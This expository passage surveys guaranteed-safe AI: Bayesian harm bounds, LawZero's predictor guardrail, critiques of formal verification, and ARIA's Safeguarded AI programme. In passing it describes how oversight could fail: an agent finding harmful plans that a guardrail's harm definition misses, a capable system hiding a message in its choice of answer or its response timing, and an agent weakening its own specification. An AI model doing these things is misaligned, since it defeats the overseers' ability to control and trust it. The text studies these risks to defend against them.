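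### Conservative predicates and permitted lists

Designers can also avoid defining harm by using a conservative predicate, one that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. For example, they could forbid the robot to move while anybody is in the building. This protects workers from collisions, falling stacks and other dangers of a moving robot, including some that nobody has thought of. But it makes the robot nearly useless during working hours, and a stationary robot can still block a fire exit. For AI systems, Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that a system have no incentive to influence the outside world.

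*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that a program that blocks every forbidden output of a language model may also have to block infinitely many permissible ones. This happens when the model can produce any finite text and no algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy, as with the policy "Never output a program that runs forever." If the program wrongly blocked only finitely many outputs, somebody could add those to it as a list of exceptions, and it would then decide the policy perfectly, which is impossible. The result holds even when the policy states exactly what its writers want, but it doesn't indicate how often mistakes would matter in practice.

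A machine can easily decide what to allow if it has a list of what is permitted. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines for making DNA that provably could not produce dangerous sequences. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thought would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that their proposal was simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else, even if somebody tampers with it.

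"On the list" is an excellent predicate for a proof, because a machine can check it letter by letter. The board must still decide which sequences are harmful. If it approves a dangerous one, the machine will make it and the proof will still be correct. The list also delays useful work, since nobody can make a new sequence until the board has examined it.

The proposal includes other devices whose specifications need only a small vocabulary, such as AI chips that work only in certain places, stop working after a certain date, or respond to a remote off switch. "Place" and "date" are far easier to ground than "harm", although a chip still needs a reliable way to determine its location.

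### Bounding the probability of harm across theories

All these methods rely on a world model that somebody has settled on. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, keep many theories of the world in play at once. Each theory gives the probability of the data so far, and the probability that an action will lead to harm. Their method has four steps:

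1. Give every theory a starting probability, called its prior.
2. Update these probabilities as data arrive, by Bayes' rule.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those above it.
4. Find the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives for the proposed action. Block the action if this is above a limit.

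Suppose the warehouse robot is about to brake hard with a tall load, and there are three theories.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that braking injures somebody |
|---|---|---|
| Tall loads almost never tip | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Tall loads sometimes tip | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Tall loads usually tip | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The average chance of injury, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 3%. With α = 0.05, the method drops the third theory and gives a bound of 20%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and gives 60%.

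Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound rarely fails. Let τ₀ be the true theory, *x* the proposed action and its context, *D* the data so far, and *K* the set of theories that the method keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior of τ₀, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every action:

P(harm | *x*, *D*, τ₀) ≤ the maximum of P(harm | *x*, *D*, τ) over all τ in *K*.

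The proof begins with the fact that data from the true theory tend to support it. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Otherwise, its probability stays above α. The total in step 3 can't exceed 1, so the method keeps the true theory, and the maximum is at least as high as the true probability of harm. If the true theory had a prior of 0.2 and α were 0.01, the guarantee would hold with a probability of just under 95%.

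The method can protect people even when the designers overlooked a variable. If the theories come from a very large collection, some may include tipping even though no engineer mentioned it. But the true theory must have a prior above zero, so the collection has to include it.

The method also takes harm as given, as a variable that is either 1 or 0. Nobody has to write a definition, but the developers need a process that produces data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work. They also point out that the variable could mean "harm has occurred" under one theory and "somebody has recorded harm" under another. The two theories fit the data equally well as long as every record is correct, but if any record is wrong, the second fits better. Christiano and colleagues' honest translator and human simulator differed in a similar way.

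A small α keeps both theories in the set. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the method may block an AI system's first attempt at it. But suppose the warehouse's accident log was only ever meant to record collisions. Falling loads would then hurt people without any harm appearing in the data, so the log's entries would be evidence against the first theory from the start.

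Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a single payout is too large. With a very small α, the method blocked almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as averaging the theories. The researchers defined harm exactly, as a payout above a threshold, so the experiment tests the bound but not the choice of harm variable.

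### LawZero's predictor

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing an approach called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. The system treats most text as evidence of what somebody said. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe, and the system records this as proof only that the company made the statement.

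Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event *H* with and without the answer's release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by α or more. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds.

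The main theorem shows that the probability of training producing a predictor that causes harm despite the guardrail is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. *C* limits how many times larger training can make that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10 million. Bengio and colleagues don't measure either number, but they give reasons to expect both to be small, chiefly that a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes and that nothing about training should favour such mistakes.

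Designers choose *H* and can state it in ordinary language. If the wording is ambiguous, the predictor can assign probabilities to several interpretations, and a dangerous interpretation makes the guardrail more cautious. This is an advance on the 2024 paper, which listed stating harm in natural language as an open problem. But whether designers have picked the right *H* is, according to the new paper, a "very difficult normative question that we do not resolve here". The paper adds that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem.

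According to the paper, an imperfect *H* is acceptable because training doesn't optimise against it. This is reasonable for the predictor by itself, but if somebody uses the predictor to check an agent that searches for high-scoring plans, the agent may find plans that do damage without counting as *H*. The paper leaves the safety of such agents for later work and doesn't settle whether the training data contain enough information for the predictor to recognise the relevant hazards.

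*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a world model's predictions more influence over AI agents didn't steadily make the agents safer. Letting the predictions constrain what an agent could do sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. These constraints could also reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and they took much more computing.

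### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used tool for testing software and says he likes formal verification. But he objects that a world model, a specification and a verifier don't solve the problem of safety: "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world, and he would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

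In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson makes a similar point with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. But according to an analysis he cites, computer and software failures make up only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, and the proof covered none of the rest. He adds that people can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one a proof describes. Ammann thinks cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware could help with that.

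Her main reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them. This is an advantage for assumptions that somebody wrote down, such as the warehouse's limit on walking speed. But nobody wrote "loads don't fall" in the warehouse model, so an auditor has no line to challenge. Hatfield-Dodds's question about what could go wrong is more likely to reveal that hazard, and people can ask it before they write the model.

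Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate world model must be possible, since the system would need one itself. That may well be true, but a specification needs a model that people can understand, and the concepts in the system's model might be unintelligible to them.

### Whether useful over-approximations are feasible

Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anybody can build a sound over-approximation of the real world that still rules out enough to be useful. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He concludes that nobody will soon be able to predict whether a new virus would harm people.

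Ammann replies that a guarantee needs much less than a full prediction. She argues that we can show a virus can't infect humans by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. That involves checking pairs of proteins in a tiny region, without simulating a body. Because the check over-approximates, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She admits that the wider scheme she builds on this idea is too hard for current technology.

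Ammann's example shows how a well-chosen predicate can replace an impossible calculation with a difficult one. But her predicate is "can enter a human cell", while the original question was about harm. A virus that can't enter human cells could still damage crops, livestock or wild species, and people could suffer as a result. Genetic material can also cause harm in ways that don't involve a virus. Even for infection, the guarantee depends on a complete list of the relevant human proteins, which vary from person to person. Her reply therefore answers Dickson's claim that a guarantee needs a simulated body, but only for one kind of harm.

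Dickson also expected AI to be little help in building models until it was far more capable than people, which he thought would be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to suggest parts of models and find counterexamples much sooner. She has turned out to be right about software, where Specula's AI-written models have exposed bugs. But Specula could check its models against recordings of real programs, and nobody can record a human body or a society in nearly as much detail.

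### People, language and the limits of scope

The critics' objections are strongest for AI systems that talk to people. Dickson asks how anybody could prove that a chatbot never misinforms. A genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and a chatbot's reply may end up in a speech or on social media, so the designers can't know whose minds to model. Another critic asked Ammann how one would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

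Ammann largely concedes this. She doesn't consider guaranteed-safe AI promising for chatbots, because language is too open, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. For a very capable system, she suggests keeping people away from its free-form output and giving it only formal problems. The system would have to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. If a planning problem had 1,024 acceptable answers, the system could hide a 10-bit message by choosing among them. If only one answer is correct, the system can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

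This is a clever way to limit effects that nobody can specify, because it restricts all messages instead of listing the harmful ones. It applies only to problems with a unique answer, although Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice of answer can carry. The calculation also covers only the content of the answer. If people can see how long the system takes to respond, the delay can carry a message too, much as timing has leaked secrets from processors.

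Ammann says guaranteed-safe AI is not a cure-all and doesn't guarantee 100% safety. It suits fields that scientists understand well and where small differences don't grow into large ones, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise present it as one approach among several, and say partial successes would be worth having even if the most ambitious plans fail.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed and well-understood fields when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and that securing power grids and computer networks would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do. But separate proofs about a power grid and a computer network don't cover how each can affect the other unless somebody also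 builds a model that includes both.

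## What the Safeguarded AI programme has set out to model and verify

Ammann now directs Safeguarded AI, which appears to be the largest practical test of these ideas. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government, is backing the programme with £59 million. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed-safe proposal.

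*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a plan for a "gatekeeper" for AI that runs physical and business systems. AI models would help experts write a world model and a specification. Other AI models would search for a proof that a controller meets the specification, and a simple program would check the proof. The controller would go into use only after the proof passed this check, with a more cautious controller ready to take over. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to beat existing methods there. He hoped success would persuade rival developers and governments to use very powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

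The thesis also set criteria for choosing the field. Scientists should already understand it well, people should be able to measure what happens in it, and small differences shouldn't ruin predictions. These criteria favour fields that already have a good vocabulary, so success in one of them would be weak evidence that the approach works in fields where people still argue over what to measure.

### A common language for world models

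Dalrymple thought the world's complexity was endless, so nobody could write a single ontology (a list of the things a model can contain) that covered all of it. He wanted a "meta-ontology", a general framework in which people and AI systems can write whatever list a task needs. Differential equations are one such framework, because they provide a way to describe changing quantities and leave the modeller to choose which ones.

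Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, keeps this goal. The language has to cover systems that mix step-by-step software with continuous physical change, predictable parts with random ones, and ordinary components with neural networks. It also has to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities (such as a 1% chance that a detector misses a person), and Knightian uncertainty, which comes only with a range (such as a walking speed between 0 and 2 m/s). It needs both because people often know what could happen but have no sound basis for saying how likely it is.

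ARIA funded 22 theory projects to work this out. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, the projects are meant to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. One candidate already exists as working software. The ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), the programme's blog, builds it from a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places when events occur. The extended version attaches data to each token, lets events happen after random delays, and lets the data change continuously in the meantime. For example, a token can represent a batch of vaccine that moves from a lorry to a warehouse while its temperature rises and its remaining shelf life decreases.

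One objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that separate proofs about a power grid and a computer network don't cover how each affects the other. A shared language would help with this. Dalrymple planned for models that connect across fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model. But even with a language that can express almost anything, the warehouse designers would have to think of recording whether a robot's load is upright before they could add an entry for it to each robot's token.

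### Harm compared with doing nothing

Ammann expects specifications to take two forms. Some are claims in probabilistic temporal logic, such as "with a probability of at least 99.9%, no spoiled batch ever reaches a patient". Others compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple gives the example of limiting the probability that the AI controller injures somebody who would have been uninjured if it had done nothing. For this specification, somebody defines *injured* as a predicate in the modelling language.

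This is stricter than comparing averages. Suppose that, in 1,000 equally likely cases, a patient is harmed in 50 if the controller does nothing and in 30 if it acts. Acting reduces harm overall. But if the patient would have been unharmed without the action in 10 of those 30 cases, the probability that the controller harms the patient is 1%.

The two totals don't determine that figure. If all 30 cases are among the 50, it is 0%, and if none of them are, it is 3%. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient on the same day, so even perfect records of the totals can't narrow that range. The figure has to come from the world model, so the proof depends on assumptions that are unusually hard to test.

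"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. For a controller that already runs a power grid, it might mean a blackout. Careless control could then injure people whom the blackout would also have injured, and they would not count as harmed by the controller. Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm needed a default for the same reason, and people had to agree on that default too.

### The supply chain project

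In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* announced that nine teams would work on applications. The best documented team, led by the software start-up HASH, studied how drug companies make and move medicines. Its report, *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, describes more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The team built a library of supply chain processes, worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn them into mathematical models, and generated artificial data for testing.

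The interviews show how much a world model in this field would have to capture. Planners often keep the logic of their decisions in their heads, including when a rule can be bent. They routinely correct their software by hand when it has no entry for something, such as an announced tariff that nobody has put into the system. HASH lists this unwritten knowledge and access to data among the main obstacles to deployment.

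The report describes six possible uses of AI and gives safety criteria for each. Some of the terms would be easy to ground, such as "temperature excursion", which is a reading outside a permitted range such as 2 to 8°C. Terms such as "unaddressed" and "disproportionate harm" would take far more work. They appear in the requirements that quality issues never go unaddressed and that no region or patient group suffers disproportionate harm.

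All the criteria are written in ordinary language. For long-range planning, HASH lists as a key requirement that "significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required", though it evidently meant to forbid such investment. A human reader can easily correct the mistake, but a faithful translation into logic would require the system to make the unnecessary investment.

The report contains no formal specification, no proof and no verified controller. HASH presented the work as research to prepare for pilots with companies in 2026, and has since said the pilots are under way. The programme's blog has published three example models, of an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of lorries and a chip factory, and the software for building such models is open source. But ARIA's programme page, though it praises the supply chain team in particular, lists no proof about a physical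 system from any of the nine teams.

A later post by HASH in the ARIA SgAI Notebook comes closer to a specification. A shipment of vaccine is late and getting warmer, and the controller can let it continue, pause it in cold storage, reroute it or send replacement stock. It must never:

- deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment
- choose an intervention that raises the risk of an excursion
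- divert stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one
- break the approved rules for handling and transport.

A controller could satisfy all four by putting every batch into cold storage and leaving it there, even though patients would get no vaccine. In the post, the risk of running out is something to minimise, along with cost and waste, and not part of the safety specification. HASH's own report had counted the timely supply of critical medicines as a matter of patient safety. The model has the variables for either choice, so whether to include supply in the specification depends only on what is defined as safe.

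### The move to software

The programme changed course before any of these projects produced a proof. It had set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting the organisation shortly before applications closed because every leading AI model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to the modelling and proof tools.

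In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, though existing first-phase projects could finish as scheduled. The agency had hoped to show a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. It now said that AI had advanced faster than it projected, that it could no longer assume developers would keep high-risk models from being openly available, and that protecting computer systems had become more urgent. Ammann adds in a May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

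Dalrymple gave two more reasons for choosing software: feedback comes faster than in physical industries, and he expected AI to change society sooner than he had before. The agency did not say it chose software because its teams couldn't find adequate terms for physical safety.

The programme's move into cybersecurity is still striking. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) argues that attacks carried out purely by "sending bits through wires" have a bounded set of routes, which could in principle be described completely. A proof that confines the software to its intended behaviour would then leave the attacker none of these routes. Nobody claims that everything that could go wrong in a warehouse can be described this completely. A program's variables are also much easier to ground than *near* or *Injured*, because the memory that holds a permission is part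 of the system itself, and no sensor has to recognise it.

The claim depends on the call's definition of a pure cyberattack, which excludes tricking people, wrongly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyberattacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks outside the category it calls fully describable. One suggested project would verify the software that decides which devices may join a private network, by proving that only authorised devices can find and reach the resources their permissions cover. The call treats the issuing of identities as a trusted input, so the theorem would still hold if an attacker persuaded the help desk to register his laptop and then used it to enter the network.

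Even inside the boundary, the vocabulary is incomplete. According to the call, the behaviour of processor instructions is often described only in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that come to light when two implementations behave differently. Researchers are still working out how to describe the order in which changes to shared memory become visible to the cores of some processors.

ARIA probably expects quicker results in software partly because software offers better vocabularies than supply chains do. This is an inference, and the same decision would also make sense for an agency that had 18 months left and saw cyberattacks rising. Energy and supply chains remain on Ammann's list of later applications. For epidemics, climate and the economy, she suggests that the target may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". In 1985, Smith recommended similar wording for all program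 proofs.

### Auditing what the proofs rest on

Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A small checker can confirm a proof of any length, whoever wrote it, so people no longer need to read the proof. They still need to read the specifications and world models, and there will be many more of both.

Her plans therefore include tools that help people say what they want, even when their knowledge is unspoken or divided among several groups. Other tools would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. According to ARIA, six more teams work on how society should shape the specifications, for instance by combining people's conflicting preferences about safety. These are sensible aims, and translating specifications back into English has already worked fairly well in experiments. Tools that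 generate edge cases have the same limit as coverage checks, since they can only vary what the model contains. Tools that draw out unspoken knowledge are more promising, because a warehouse worker who has seen a load fall may mention it if asked.

ARIA planned a more direct check for the cybersecurity projects, in which an independent red team tries to break each system. It did so because, as it acknowledges in its call, a specification may be incomplete, designers may overlook real routes of attack, and the trusted base may fail. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies for six weeks while the red team watches, then the red team attacks for a week, and both sides' findings shape the next target. All specifications and proofs must be public.

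Counting the successful attacks that exploit the specification, the assumptions or the trusted base across eight projects could give a first estimate of how often each of the three fails, at least against skilled attackers with full access. The case reports on verified software can't provide such an estimate. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, and the programme page lists no results from the attacks yet.

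### Learned world models with a measured error

Experts can't write a model by hand for every place an AI system may work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn their world models in a form that a verifier can check, and that each model include a measure of its error. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no new experiments, but it builds on earlier work in which agents learned such models with measurable errors.

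Like the test for a sound abstraction, the abstraction error compares what the world does, described in the model's terms, with what the model predicts. It is the distance between the two probability distributions. If the model misplaces at most ε of the probability from every state, we can use ε directly in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance of a collision during a delivery of 1,000 steps, and ε is one in 100,000. The errors can add at most about 1 percentage point, so the true chance is at most about 2%.

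In practice, an agent can measure the error only where it has been. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has trained in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data, and to keep updating the error as conditions change. Most existing estimates can't do this because they assume that the data always come from the same distribution or that the agent has already explored everything.

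Marking a route as uncertified would improve on a proof that doesn't indicate where its model may be unreliable. It works for places and situations that the model can represent but has too little data on. It could still miss the falling stack, because the error measures that Delgrange builds on compare predicted events and rewards, and the rewards would come from a specification that doesn't mention loads.

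Delgrange also wants a language model to revise the specification when the world changes, for example when a blocked corridor makes a requirement impossible to satisfy. The language model would propose a new specification and a new world model, a verifier would check them, and successful checks could serve as rewards in training. This would make the robot more adaptable, but it would also bring back the incentive to weaken the specification, unless somebody compares each new version with what the people in the warehouse want.
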